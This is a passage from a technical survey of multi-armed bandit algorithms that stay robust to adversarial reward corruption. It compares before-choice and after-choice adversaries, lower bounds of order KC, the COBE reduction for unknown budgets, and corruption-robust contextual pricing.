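Proofs that rely on random draws to dilute the corruption need more care than the C/n argument. For example, BARBAR's proof has to show that, in an epoch of N rounds with n planned pulls of an arm, the corruption moves the arm's average by no more than about C/N.

Let Y_t be 1 if BARBAR draws the arm in round t of an epoch and 0 otherwise. Each draw has probability q = n/N. Write s_t for the true reward and c_t for the change. Gupta and colleagues split the arm's estimated mean into

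$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t Y_t s_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_t Y_t c_t .$$

BARBAR keeps its probabilities fixed throughout the epoch, so the adversary's actions during the epoch don't affect the first sum. The terms of that sum are independent, so a standard bound applies.

The second sum would also have independent terms if the adversary were oblivious. An adaptive adversary can make c_t depend on earlier draws, for instance by stopping after its first hit. But it still has to choose c_t before the draw in round t. Given everything that has happened up to that point, including the current true rewards, (Y_t − q)c_t therefore averages zero. A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence. Freedman's inequality bounds the sum of such a sequence without requiring independence. It uses the largest possible size of a term, which is 1 here, and the sum of the conditional variances,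 which is at most qC if C is the corruption in this epoch. The result is that, except with probability δ,

$$\sum_t Y_t c_t \le 2qC + \log(1/\delta).$$

One qC term is the expected corruption of the arm's pulls, and the other comes from the variance. Dividing their sum, 2qC, by n gives the required 2C/N.

In the earlier example, an arm has 100 planned pulls in an epoch of 10,000 rounds and the adversary has 100 units of corruption, so on average one unit hits the arm. With δ set to one in a million, the inequality allows about 16. If the adversary picks 100 rounds in advance and uses a full unit in each, the number of hits is binomial and exceeds 8 with probability below one in a million. The inequality is looser because its logarithmic term must also cover adversaries that stop early. An adversary that quits after its first hit has a 1% chance of hitting with its first unit, and in that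 case all the corruption it has used hits the arm, which is 100 times the expected fraction q.

Lykouris and colleagues use the same kind of inequality for subsampling. They bound the slow copy's corruption by ln(1/δ) + 3 units, with 1 for the expected corruption and ln(1/δ) + 2 for deviations from it.

### Realized and expected corruption

An adaptive adversary's total corruption can be correlated with the learner's luck. After 20 genuine showings of each of the two ads, the worse one has more clicks in about 7% of games. An adversary can wait to see whether this happens and attack only if it does, because it then needs fewer fake clicks. A proof therefore cannot treat corruption and sampling error as independent, and must allow for both misleading the learner in the same direction.

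Freedman's inequality still holds when the corruption C is random, so Gupta and colleagues can bound the regret of each run in terms of the corruption in that run, with probability at least 1 − δ. To bound expected regret, they set δ = 1/T. The runs where the bound fails then add at most T · 1/T = 1 to the expected regret, and averaging the bound over the other runs replaces C with E[C].

A regret bound in terms of expected corruption does not imply one in terms of realized corruption. Suppose an adversary uses 1,000 units of corruption in 1% of runs and none in the rest, so that E[C] is 10. A bound of 10 on expected regret would allow a regret of 1,000 in 1% of runs, even if the adversary did nothing in those runs. A bound in terms of realized corruption rules this out with high probability.

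Averaging also requires care when a bound is not linear in C. In this example, the average of √C is 0.32, which is below √E[C] = 3.2, so it is safe to replace C with its average in a √C bound. The same replacement would make a bound of order C² too small, because the average of C² is 10,000 and E[C]² is 100.

When regret is computed from the observed rewards, adaptivity also matters for the choice between pseudo-regret and realized regret. If an adversary fixes all the observed rewards in advance, the best arm is the same in every run, and pseudo-regret equals expected realized regret. An adaptive adversary can make the best arm depend on the learner's draws, so the two can differ. According to Zimmert and Seldin, Auer and Chiang proved that no algorithm with optimal pseudo-regret on stochastic rewards can also have optimal expected realized regret against adaptive adversaries.

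### Contamination that preserves the gap

Some models restrict the adversary so that the best arm always keeps a clear lead. *One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits* (Seldin and Slivkins, 2014) allows contamination that on average reduces the gap by at most half. As Zimmert and Seldin state the model, the adversary may change at most tΔ(a)/4 observations of a worse arm a by round t, and at most tΔ_min/4 of the best arm. Each arm's average then moves by at most a quarter of the gap.

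For the two ads with a gap of 0.2, this allows 5% of each ad's rewards to be false, or 50,000 per ad over a million rounds. Seldin and Slivkins' algorithm, EXP3++, still keeps its regret polylogarithmic in T. A bound with a term of order C would allow a regret of at least 50,000.

The restriction is severe at the start, however. The adversary cannot change anything before round 20, and by round 222 it can have changed at most 11 rewards per ad, far fewer than the attack on arm elimination requires. Gupta and colleagues call the model very restrictive for this reason. Lykouris and colleagues object that a saboteur would put false data at the beginning, where the model forbids it, to reverse the order of the arms. They also describe the model's contamination as oblivious.

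The halved gap understates the adversary's freedom later in the game. An adversary that does nothing for 95,000 rounds can corrupt both ads in the next 5,000 and reverse their order throughout that period, while the gap in their totals stays at least half its original size. This is why Zimmert and Seldin could not extend their logarithmic bound for Tsallis-INF to this model. They withdrew an earlier proof as incorrect and list whether the bound holds as an open question.

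A constant gap between the best arm and the others does not protect an algorithm that compares average rewards from different periods. UCB and Thompson sampling performed poorly in the simulation mentioned earlier, even though the gap was Δ in every round. The environment alternates on a preset schedule between periods where the best arm's reward is 1 and the others' is 1 − Δ, and periods where these rewards are Δ and 0. Each period is 1.6 times as long as the last. When rewards drop, the best arm's average falls because the learner is pulling it. The other arms keep their high averages from the better period, so they start to look attractive.

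Gupta and colleagues also consider an adversary that corrupts only the first C rounds, with C unknown to the learner. Restarting arm elimination from scratch at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is enough against this adversary, and gives regret of order C plus the usual terms, up to logarithmic factors. In the ad example, the learner discards all the false data from the 222-round attack at round 256. But the restart times are public, so even an oblivious adversary can plan around them if the threat model allows it to corrupt later rounds instead. If it fakes the 222 rounds after the restart at round 524,288, the platform shows the worse ad for the rest of a million-round game and loses about 95,000 clicks.

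## Corruption chosen before or after the learner acts

An adaptive adversary knows everything that happened in earlier rounds, but it may still have to commit to a change before the learner draws an arm. Other adversaries can act after the draw, such as malicious software on visitors' computers that detects which ad a platform has shown and deletes any click on it. Against a learner that randomizes, acting after the draw can multiply the damage by the number of arms.

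### Two protocols and their names

In both protocols the learner first computes a probability for each arm.

| | Before-choice adversary | After-choice adversary |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before the learner draws an arm | After the learner draws an arm |
| What it knows about the current round | The probabilities and, in most papers, every arm's true reward | The drawn arm and its true reward |
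| What it chooses | A change for every arm | A change for the drawn arm |
| Usual limit | C_max | C_act |

Unlike C_max, C_act counts only changes to the rewards of the arms that the learner pulled:

$$C_{\text{act}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |\tilde r_t(a_t) - r_t(a_t)|.$$

C_act can never exceed C_max.

Papers name the two adversaries inconsistently. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) and *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) call the before-choice adversary "weak" and the after-choice adversary "strong". *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also calls the after-choice adversary "strong", but it calls the before-choice adversary "medium" and an oblivious adversary "weak". It also reserves "corruption" for changes made before the choice and "attack" for changes made after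 it, whereas *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) uses both words for an after-choice adversary. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) calls after-choice attacks "targeted" and before-choice attacks "oblivious", and applies "oblivious" even to the adaptive adversary of Lykouris and colleagues.

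The notation also differs between papers. Lykouris et al. and Gupta et al. write C for C_max, while Wang et al. and Liu et al. write C for C_act and use C′ or C_∞ for C_max. A bound of order KC can therefore be a quite different guarantee depending on the paper.

### What it costs to corrupt an unlikely arm

Suppose an arm always has a true reward of 1, and the learner draws it with probability 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds. The learner estimates the arm's total reward as EXP3 does, by dividing each observed reward by 0.01, the probability of the draw. Each of the roughly 100 draws adds 100 to the estimate, which ends up near the true total of 10,000.

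Suppose an adversary wants to halve the learner's estimate of a rarely pulled arm's mean reward by changing rewards to 0. If the adversary acts after the learner chooses, it can wait until the learner pulls that arm and change the reward in half of those pulls. If it acts before the learner chooses, it has to change the arm's reward in half of all rounds, even though the learner pulls a different arm in nearly all of them.

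| | Before-choice | After-choice |
|---|---|---|
| Units of corruption used | 5,000 | 50 |
| Units that the learner observes | about 50 | 50 |
| Fall in the estimated total | about 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Fall per unit used | 1 | 100 |

When the adversary corrupts the reward after seeing which arm the learner chose, each unit of corruption shifts the importance-weighted estimate for that arm by 1/p, where p is the probability of choosing the arm. When the adversary must choose the corruption before the learner acts, each unit shifts the estimate by only 1 on average, because, as *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* explains, the weight 1/p applies only with probability p.

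This is enough to defeat EXP3, which recovered easily from the 222-round attack on the two ads. Suppose malicious software deletes every click on the better ad. The platform then sees click probabilities of 0 and 0.4 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. EXP3's guarantee covers any rewards, including these, so its observed regret over a million rounds is at most about 1,700. Each showing of the better ad adds 0.4 to the observed regret, so the platform shows that ad at most about 4,200 times on average, and the software deletes at most about 2,500 clicks. In the remaining 996,000 rounds the platform shows the worse ad, for a true regret of about 199,000.

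A before-choice adversary could produce the same observations, but it would not know when the platform would show the better ad, so it would have to prepare a deletion in every round where the visitor would have clicked on that ad. That is about 600,000 deletions.

Wang and colleagues similarly compare attacks made before and after the learner chooses an action. An attack made after the choice may need only order log T corruption, while one made before it needs order T. This difference exists only if the learner randomizes, because an adaptive adversary can predict the choices of a deterministic algorithm such as UCB.

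Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB, described earlier, uses corruption of order log T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduces this to order √(log T), ignoring smaller factors, and proves that no attack can use much less. Zuo's attack lowers the first few rewards of each unwanted arm by amounts that grow with √(log T). It therefore needs a threat model that does not limit the size of a single change, and it would not work on rewards restricted to between 0 and 1.

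### Why the damage grows with the number of arms

If the learner knows the budget C, the unavoidable extra regret from corruption is of order C when the budget limits C_max and the adversary acts before the learner chooses an arm. Wang and colleagues show that it is of order KC, where K is the number of arms, when the budget limits C_act and the adversary acts after the choice. Their lower bound comes from Bogunovic and colleagues, who proved it for linear bandits using an example that is an ordinary K-armed bandit.

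Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. The adversary changes the good arm's reward to 0 the first C times the learner pulls it. The learner observes only zeros until it has pulled the good arm more than C times, so until then its choices cannot depend on which arm is good.

In the first KC/2 rounds, even a learner that sees only zeros cannot pull more than half of the arms over C times each, because that would take more than KC/2 pulls. If the good arm's position is random, then with probability at least one half the learner has pulled it at most C times. In that case, at least KC/2 − C pulls went to arms with zero reward, and each of those pulls added 1 to the regret. For some position of the good arm, the regret is at least the average over positions, so every learner has regret of order KC on some instance (for more than two arms), even if it knows C and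 the adversary's strategy.

With a budget of 1,000, this gives a regret of at least 4,000 for ten arms and 49,000 for 100 arms, with probability at least one half. A before-choice adversary that hides the good arm in the same way uses one unit of its budget every round, whichever arm the learner pulls, so the budget runs out after 1,000 rounds. By then the learner has lost at most 1,000, however many arms there are.

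If the good arm is better by a smaller gap Δ, the adversary can disguise it for C/Δ pulls, and the learner has to try each of the other arms about that many times. The learner loses Δ on each of these pulls, so the total loss is still of order KC, although the game has to last longer.

Arm elimination with widened intervals achieves the matching upper bound. The C/n argument involves only changes that the learner observed, so it holds for either timing. Each bad arm therefore costs at most order log T/Δ + C, as before, and the total is of order

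$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta(a)} + K C_{\text{act}} .$$

Wang and colleagues prove this bound whether the corruption is chosen before or after the learner acts. Later algorithms removed the factor K from BARBAR's bound for corruption chosen before the learner acts, but no algorithm can remove it when the corruption is chosen afterward.

The first term is useless when some gaps are tiny, so Wang and colleagues also give a version that stops eliminating arms at some point. Pick a threshold g. After about log T/g² + C/g pulls of each arm, the algorithm has dropped every arm whose gap is much larger than g. It can then divide the remaining rounds equally among the survivors, which costs at most about gT. The total is of order K log T/g + gT + KC. Choosing g = √(K log T/T) makes this

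$$\sqrt{KT \log T} + K C_{\text{act}},$$

which matches a lower bound of order √(KT) + KC apart from the logarithm. A different stopping point gives √(KT(log T + C)). That has a better-looking dependence on C, but √(KTC) is smaller than KC only when KC exceeds T, and then neither bound guarantees anything. The paper uses this version as a component of an algorithm for unknown budgets, which are much harder to handle after the choice than before it.

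Wang and colleagues simulated Jun and colleagues' attack on ten arms with means from 0.9 down to 0.45, over 200,000 rounds and with budgets of up to 9,000. They report that algorithms designed for corruption chosen before the learner acts performed poorly, while arm elimination with widened intervals had sublinear regret. The sublinear regret is hard to reconcile with the published pseudocode. At a budget of 9,000, each arm would have 20,000 pulls by the end if the algorithm had eliminated none. Even then, the algorithm would eliminate an arm only if its average were more than 0.9 below the highest average, and the largest true gap is 0.45. It would therefore pull all ten arms equally often, and its regret would be 45,000. The simulations may have used smaller constants than the pseudocode.

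The factor K also explains how much regret corruption adds when there are infinitely many arms. Kang and colleagues study problems such as pricing, where similar arms have similar mean rewards. Suppose a seller can set any price between 0 and 1, and the mean reward changes by no more than the price does. A learner that tries only K evenly spaced prices loses up to about T/K by missing the best one, and corruption chosen after it acts adds about KC. The two terms are equal when K = √(T/C), which gives a total of order √(CT). Kang and colleagues prove that regret of this order is unavoidable in the one-dimensional case, even for a learner that knows C. Over a million rounds, a corruption budget of 100 adds about 10,000 to the regret, as much as the usual regret of order T^{2/3} without corruption.

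### Timing as a way of counting

An after-choice adversary is equivalent to a before-choice adversary whose budget limits C_act instead of C_max. Liu and colleagues give a short proof. Let e(H, a) be the change the after-choice adversary makes when the history is H and the learner has just drawn arm a. A before-choice adversary also knows H, so it can work out e(H, a) for every arm and prepare those changes in advance. Whichever arm the learner draws, the observed reward and the size of the change are the same in both cases. In the other direction, an after-choice adversary can take any prepared list of changes, wait for the draw and apply the entry for the drawn arm, which again gives the same observed reward and the same C_act.

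The rule may also depend on the true reward of the drawn arm. An adversary that acts before the choice must then either know every arm's true reward, as in Lykouris and colleagues, or be allowed to submit a rule that depends on those rewards.

The click-deleting software could fix its plan before every draw, deleting all clicks on the better ad and leaving the worse one unchanged. The plan's total corruption is at most about 2,500 on average under C_act, but 600,000 under C_max. Seeing the learner's arm first does not let the adversary show the learner anything new; it only lets the adversary skip changes that the learner would never have observed.

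A regret bound in terms of C_act therefore holds whether the corruption is chosen before or after the learner acts. It also holds when C_max replaces C_act, because C_max is at least as large. A bound in terms of C_max does not imply the same bound in terms of C_act.

The equivalence also shows how much randomization helps the learner. If the learner is deterministic, an adaptive before-choice adversary can predict the next arm and corrupt only that one, so C_max equals C_act. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that deterministic algorithms for linear bandits cannot achieve the best possible bound in C_max. The same argument works for ordinary multi-armed bandits, because the adversary in the KC lower bound can disguise the good arm with one unit of corruption per pull, whether it sees the pull or predicts it. The best achievable corruption terms for a known budget C are as follows.

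| Learner | Budget limits C_max | Budget limits C_act |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | KC | KC |
| Randomized | C | KC |

Tsallis-INF and the other algorithms with a corruption term of order C all randomize their choice of arm. Arm elimination with widened intervals chooses arms deterministically, so the factor K in its corruption term is unavoidable even when the adversary must choose the corruption before the learner acts.

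The choice of threat model should depend more on what uses up the adversary's resources than on what the adversary sees. A bot that searches for a product and then decides whether to click acts after the platform has chosen an ad. But each search counts toward the adversary's limit whichever ad appears. If that limit is 1,000 searches, C_max is at most 1,000, and guarantees for before-choice corruption apply. Software already on visitors' computers can act in any round without using up such a limit. If its only limit is that deleting too many clicks would get it detected, C_act is the right measure.

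### When the true rewards are adversarial too

In Yang and colleagues' model, an adversary fixes every arm's rewards before the game, so true rewards need not come from fixed distributions. After the learner pulls an arm, a separate attacker can change that arm's reward, within a total budget. Their example is a network that learns which route is fastest while delays vary unpredictably. An attacker who detects packets on a route can flood it with dummy traffic to make it look slow.

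If the attacker had to act before the learner chose, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits would already handle the problem, because they allow arbitrary reward sequences. Such an algorithm has observed regret of order √(KT), and converting this to true regret adds at most 2C_max. Liu and colleagues note that EXP3.P, a variant of EXP3 whose guarantee holds with high probability even against adaptive adversaries, achieves √(KT) + C_max in this way, up to logarithms.

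Yang and colleagues explain that their attacker is more powerful than an adaptive adversary because it sees the current action. By the equivalence above, one can still write down an altered reward for every arm before the draw, and EXP3.P still has low observed regret on those rewards. But the conversion to true regret fails because it requires a limit on C_max, not just on C_act. In the attack on EXP3, observed regret was at most 1,700 and C_act at most 2,500, but true regret was about 199,000.

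*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* points out that in linear bandits the altered rewards need not be a linear function of the action, so an algorithm for adversarial linear bandits may not even have low observed regret.

Yang and colleagues mainly use a mixed form of regret, which compares the benchmark's original rewards with the altered rewards that the learner received. This suits the network example because the packets do arrive late. Mixed regret differs from true regret by at most C_act, so using it does not change the order of their bound. Bogunovic and colleagues also say that counting corruption as part of the reward changes regret by at most order C. When corruption is measured by C_act, this claim holds only if the benchmark keeps its original rewards.

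The learner in Yang and colleagues knows C and protects itself by adding a bonus to some observed rewards. If the attacker uses its whole budget on an arm when that arm's probability is p, the estimate of the arm's total reward falls by C/p. The greatest possible damage therefore depends on the lowest probability at which the learner has drawn the arm. Call this q, with q = 1 at the start. When the learner draws the arm at a new low p, it adds a bonus of

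$$C\left(1 - \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

to the observed reward. Dividing by p, as EXP3 does, raises the estimate by C/p − C/q. The next time the arm reaches a new low, p takes the place of q, so the successive increases add up to C/p − C for the latest p. This offsets the worst possible attack, apart from a remainder of at most C.

The formula can give a bonus above 1, but the attacker can lower a reward by at most 1 per round. The learner therefore caps the bonus at 1 and reduces q only by a factor of 1 − 1/C, which leaves the rest of the bonus for later draws. With C = 100, if an arm's probability drops from 0.02 to 0.01 and stays there, the learner adds a bonus of 1 to each of about 69 draws before q reaches 0.01.

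These bonuses make bad arms look better than they are, which adds to the regret. Since 1 − x is at most −ln x, the bonuses for one arm sum to at most C ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the lowest probability the algorithm allows. The algorithm mixes in enough uniform exploration to keep p_min of order 1/√(KT), ignoring logarithms. For two arms, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the bonuses for each arm therefore come to at most about 7,400. Over all K arms the cost is of order KC log T, and the regret bound is of order

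$$\sqrt{KT \log K} + K C_{\text{act}} \log T .$$

The KC lower bound also applies here, because rewards that are always 1 for one arm and 0 for the rest are a special case of rewards fixed in advance. Letting the true rewards vary arbitrarily therefore increases the regret due to corruption chosen after the learner acts by at most a logarithmic factor.

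## Known and unknown budgets

Arm elimination with widened intervals takes the corruption budget as an input, but this input can be any upper bound B on the actual corruption C, because corruption that moves an average by at most C/n also moves it by at most B/n. A "known" budget therefore means a valid upper bound. In *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, Kim, Lee and Yun (2026) note that their algorithm's guarantee also holds with an upper bound in place of C, but that an overestimate can raise the regret.

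The table shows how much the algorithm loses over a million rounds when B is set too high or too low, for the two ads with click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The adversary fakes clicks as in the 222-round attack for as long as the algorithm keeps the better ad.

| Assumed budget B | Typical regret without an attack | Corruption the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550 | 133 |
| 50 | 740 | 330 |
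| 222 | 1,300 | 870 |
| 1,000 | 3,400 | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 45,000 | 51,000 |

If the attack succeeds, the regret is close to 200,000. The formal guarantee no longer holds once C exceeds B, although in this example the adversary needs at least 2.5 times B to succeed. Wang and colleagues call this behavior "robust-or-not". Overestimating the budget adds regret roughly in proportion to B, while underestimating it can make the regret linear in T.

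BARBAR and Tsallis-INF take no budget as input, so for ordinary bandits with before-choice corruption, a learner that doesn't know C loses at most logarithmic factors. In more complicated problems, an algorithm that needs B is often easier to design, and a general reduction can then remove that need.

### Running learners with different budgets

In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) present COBE, a procedure that takes any suitable algorithm for a known budget and runs several copies of it, each tuned to a different budget.

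1. Guess a budget of about √T. A smaller guess would not improve the final bound, which contains a term of order √T anyway.
2. Create one copy of the algorithm for the guessed budget, one for twice that budget, one for four times, and so on up to about T.
3. In each round, draw one copy at random. The copy for twice the guess has probability 1/4, the copy for four times the guess has probability 1/8, and so on. The copy for the guess itself has the remaining probability, slightly more than one half. Only the drawn copy chooses an action and learns from the result.
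4. Divide each copy's total reward by its probability, which estimates what it would have earned by running in every round. If a copy with a lower budget has clearly done worse than one with a higher budget, double the guess and start again from step 2.

Suppose a game lasts a million rounds and the adversary uses 20,000 units of corruption. The first guess at the budget is 1,024. The copy for a budget of 32,768 runs in one round out of 64, so it receives about 310 units and can set its internal budget to about 32,768/64 = 512, plus a margin for chance. The copy for 1,024 runs in half the rounds and receives about 10,000 units, far more than it allows for. This copy may have discarded the best arm, but the copy for 32,768 has not, and step 4 compares the two.

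In the subsampling method of Lykouris and colleagues, the slow copy tolerates only a few units of corruption, so it runs about once in C rounds. COBE's copies each tolerate about √T units, so the copy with the right budget can run about once in C/√T rounds. This makes an additive bound possible.

To see why, let α be the probability of the copy whose budget is just large enough, which is about √T/C if C is larger than √T. This copy runs in about αT rounds with an internal budget of about √T, so its own regret is of order √(αT) + √T. Dividing by α gives its regret at the scale of the whole game:

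$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\alpha T} + \sqrt{T}\right) \approx \sqrt{C\sqrt{T}} + C.$$

The first term on the right is at most the average of C and √T, so the total is of order √T + C. Unless the test in step 4 stops the run, the other copies' scaled rewards cannot be much lower. With high probability, the test never rejects a guess that is at least C, so the guess stays below 2C or at its starting value. The number of restarts is at most logarithmic in T. According to Liu and colleagues, the reduction multiplies the regret bound for a known budget by log T.

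The constants are large. In the example, if the copy for 1,024 is stuck on the worse ad while the copy for 32,768 shows the better one, the gap between their scaled rewards grows by 0.2 per round. With a failure probability of 1%, the test's allowance for chance exceeds this gap for the first 1.9 million rounds, so comparing these two copies cannot trigger a restart in a game of a million rounds.

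### When the reduction works

The reduction requires the adversary to fix each round's corruption before the learner draws a copy, and the budget to limit C_max. If the adversary could see which copy was running, it could use all 20,000 units in the rounds that run the copy designed for about 500. Kim and colleagues cite this as one reason the reduction does not directly apply to their after-choice setting.

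The original algorithm must also guarantee that, with high probability, its regret up to every round t is of order √t plus a multiple of its assumed budget, for as long as the corruption so far stays within that budget. A bound that holds only at the end is not enough, because COBE may stop a copy at any time. Kim and colleagues add that linear dependence on C is not sufficient either, because their bound has a leading term that shrinks when rewards are less noisy, and the reduction does not directly preserve this advantage.

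Wei and colleagues also assume a limit on the corruption in any single round, which the learner can usually enforce by clipping extreme observations. One policy must also be the best in every context, which always holds in an ordinary bandit. The basic reduction assumes stochastic true rewards, but Liu and colleagues report that Jin and colleagues extended the idea to adversarial rewards in 2024.

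COBE's bound contains √T even when the gaps are large. A second procedure by Wei and colleagues replaces √T with the smaller of √T and 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. It finds the policy that the lowest-budget copy plays most often and then mostly plays that policy. Another learner, restricted to the other policies, occasionally checks whether any of them does as well. If the first policy's lead looks too small, the procedure doubles the guess and starts again. The procedure requires a unique best policy and, unlike COBE, treats irregular changes in the contexts as corruption.

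### Two worlds that look the same

No such reduction is possible for after-choice corruption. Consider two worlds, each with two arms and no randomness in the rewards:

| | Arm 1 pays | Arm 2 pays | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| World B | 0.5 | 1 | Changes arm 2's reward to 0 whenever the learner pulls it |

The game lasts a million rounds. Suppose the learner does not know C and has an expected regret of at most 1,000 in world A. Each pull of arm 2 adds 0.5 to the regret there, so the learner pulls it at most 2,000 times on average.

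In world B, the learner sees the same rewards, so it behaves the same way. It again pulls arm 2 at most 2,000 times on average, and the adversary uses one unit of corruption each time. The other 998,000 or more pulls go to arm 1, where the learner loses 0.5 per pull. With about 2,000 units of corruption, the adversary causes regret of at least 499,000.

The adversary's total is random here, but the argument also works with a fixed cap of 4,000 units. By Markov's inequality, the learner would pull arm 2 more than 4,000 times in world A with probability at most one half. In all other runs, the disguise lasts for the whole game and the regret in world B is at least 498,000, so the expected regret is at least 249,000.

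A learner that knows the cap can keep trying arm 2 until it has seen more than 4,000 zeros. This causes about 2,000 regret in world A, twice the amount allowed above, but it prevents the adversary from hiding arm 2 throughout world B. A learner that doesn't know C cannot tell how many zeros are enough.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) extends a two-dimensional result by Bogunovic and colleagues to linear bandits of dimension d. Suppose a learner's expected regret is at most R on every uncorrupted instance, with R much smaller than T. Then an after-choice adversary can force expected regret of order T with corruption of order R/d. The proof uses d ordinary arms, so it also applies to a K-armed bandit with K = d.

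The attacker needs less corruption when there are more arms, because the learner has to divide its exploration among them. If world A has nine arms that give a reward of 0, instead of just one such arm, a regret of 1,000 still allows only 2,000 pulls of bad arms in total. At least one of the nine gets at most 222 pulls on average, and world B makes that arm the best one.

The attack also works when rewards are noisy. Kim and colleagues extend the argument to Gaussian rewards, where subtracting a constant from every reward of the hidden arm reproduces its distribution in world A exactly. If that arm is worse by Δ in world A and better by Δ in world B, the adversary must subtract 2Δ per pull. The learner can pull bad arms at most R/Δ times in world A without its regret exceeding R, so the adversary needs at most 2R units on average, regardless of Δ.

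A before-choice adversary needs a larger budget to attack a well-designed randomizing learner. To hide arm 2 throughout world B, it would have to prepare a change in every round, which would use a million units under C_max. With 4,000 units, it can hide arm 2 for only 4,000 rounds. If the learner pulls arm 2 at random with probability 0.002 in every round, only about 8 of its 2,000 pulls of arm 2 fall in those rounds, and the learner sees a reward of 1 on the rest.

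The learner must also spread its exploration over time. If it makes all 2,000 exploratory pulls in the first 4,000 rounds, the adversary can hide every one of them. A deterministic learner is vulnerable even if it spreads its pulls, because the adversary can predict them. The impossibility result therefore holds for deterministic learners under C_max as well as C_act.

### The trade-off between T and C

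Wang and colleagues use this result to limit which regret bounds are possible for after-choice corruption with an unknown budget. Suppose an algorithm has regret of order

$$T^{\alpha} + C^{\beta}$$

for every C, with α at least 1/2 and below 1. Without corruption, its regret is of order T^α. An adversary can therefore force regret of order T with corruption of order T^α. The bound must allow for this, so (T^α)^β has to be at least of order T, which requires β ≥ 1/α.

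With the smallest possible exponent on T, α = 1/2, the bound cannot be better than √T + C². Accepting regret of order T^{2/3} on clean data allows C^{3/2} in place of C². No bound can be polylogarithmic in T plus a fixed power of C. An example is the attack by Jun and colleagues on UCB, which needs changes of order only log T.

Liu and colleagues note that a learner can achieve a regret bound of √T + C² by assuming a corruption budget of √T. If C is at most √T, the assumption is valid and the regret is of order √T. If C is larger, the regret could be as high as T, but the bound still holds because C² is larger than T. The guarantee is therefore less gradual than the C² term suggests, since it does not depend on C up to √T and is trivial for any larger C.

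The guess of √T is the largest that leaves the order of worst-case regret unchanged. With K arms, regret on clean data can be of order √(KT), and assuming a budget B adds about KB. The two terms are equal when B = √(T/K). On easier instances, the guess can increase regret substantially. With a gap of 0.2, assuming a budget of 1,000 raises regret on the two ads from about 550 to 3,400.

A learner can tolerate more corruption if it accepts more regret on clean data. He et al. show that a linear bandit learner willing to accept regret R can guess a corruption budget of R/d and keep its regret at about R whenever the true budget C is at most R/d. Their lower bound implies that no algorithm with the same worst-case regret on clean data can tolerate much more corruption, so a fixed guess achieves the best worst-case trade-off up to logarithms and constants.

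Wang and colleagues nevertheless develop algorithms that do not settle on a single budget. One of them doubles the phase length and halves the assumed budget after each phase. The assumed budget falls below C when each arm gets on the order of T/C pulls per phase. C units of corruption can then move an arm's average reward by about C²/T, so an arm that wrongly replaces the best one is worse by only about that much, and playing it for T rounds adds about C² regret. The full regret bound is of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithmic factors.

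They also apply existing model-selection algorithms to copies with different budgets. Unlike in COBE, each copy has to allow for all of C, because the adversary can target that copy's rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the resulting bounds are KC√T or √(KC)·T^{2/3}, depending on the selection algorithm.

Wang and colleagues conclude that none of these three bounds is best for every C. For each of them, however, some fixed guess does at least as well, up to constant and logarithmic factors. A guess of √(T/K) matches or improves on the phased bound and on KC√T, since both exceed T once C is larger than the guess. A guess of T^{2/3}/K does the same for √(KC)·T^{2/3}. The phased algorithm may degrade more gradually in practice, but its worst-case bound does not show this.

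### Unknown corruption in pricing

Even when an additive bound is possible without knowing C, not knowing C can still weaken the regret guarantee, though less severely. Castiglioni and Stradi (2026), in *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing*, study a seller who meets a new buyer in every round, posts a price and learns only whether a sale took place. The buyer's valuation is a linear function of d observable features, with weights unknown to the seller, and the buyer accepts any price up to this valuation. An adversary can falsify the sale report in C rounds. Regret is the sum of the valuations minus the revenue the seller actually earned.

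If the seller knows C, Castiglioni and Stradi achieve regret of order Cd + d² log T, even if the adversary waits to see the price before deciding whether to corrupt the round. If the seller does not know C, the adversary must make that decision before the seller draws a price, although it can choose the false report afterwards. The regret is then of order

$$Cd + d^2 \log T + d \log T \log(T/\delta)$$

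with probability at least 1 − δ.

The timing restriction matters for the same reason as in the two-world example above. Suppose the buyer's valuation is always 1/2 in one world and always 1 in the other. Only prices above 1/2 can distinguish the worlds, and each such price loses a sale worth 1/2 in the first world. A seller whose regret in that world is 1,000 can therefore post at most 2,000 such prices. If the adversary could see each price before deciding whether to corrupt the report, it could make the second world look like the first by falsifying at most 2,000 reports.

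To detect errors caused by past corruption, the seller's algorithm usually posts a price at or just below its estimate of the valuation and occasionally posts one slightly above. A sale at the higher price suggests the estimate is too low, and a refusal at the lower price suggests it is too high. In either case, the algorithm discards the data behind the estimate and collects new data. Testing the higher price too often loses sales when the estimate is correct, while testing it too rarely leaves the seller charging too little.

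These tests account for the additional logarithm. Castiglioni and Stradi prove that an algorithm that does not know C cannot guarantee regret of order C plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T, if the guarantee must hold with probability at least 1 − 1/T for every C. This holds even if every buyer has the same valuation and the adversary chooses the corrupted rounds before the game begins.

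The proof uses two valuations, 1/2 and 1. In one example with a valuation of 1, the adversary corrupts the first 1,000 rounds of the game and 1,000 rounds chosen at random from rounds 1,001 to 9,000, so C is 2,000. In corrupted rounds, it reports a sale only if the price is at most 1/2, as would happen with a valuation of 1/2.

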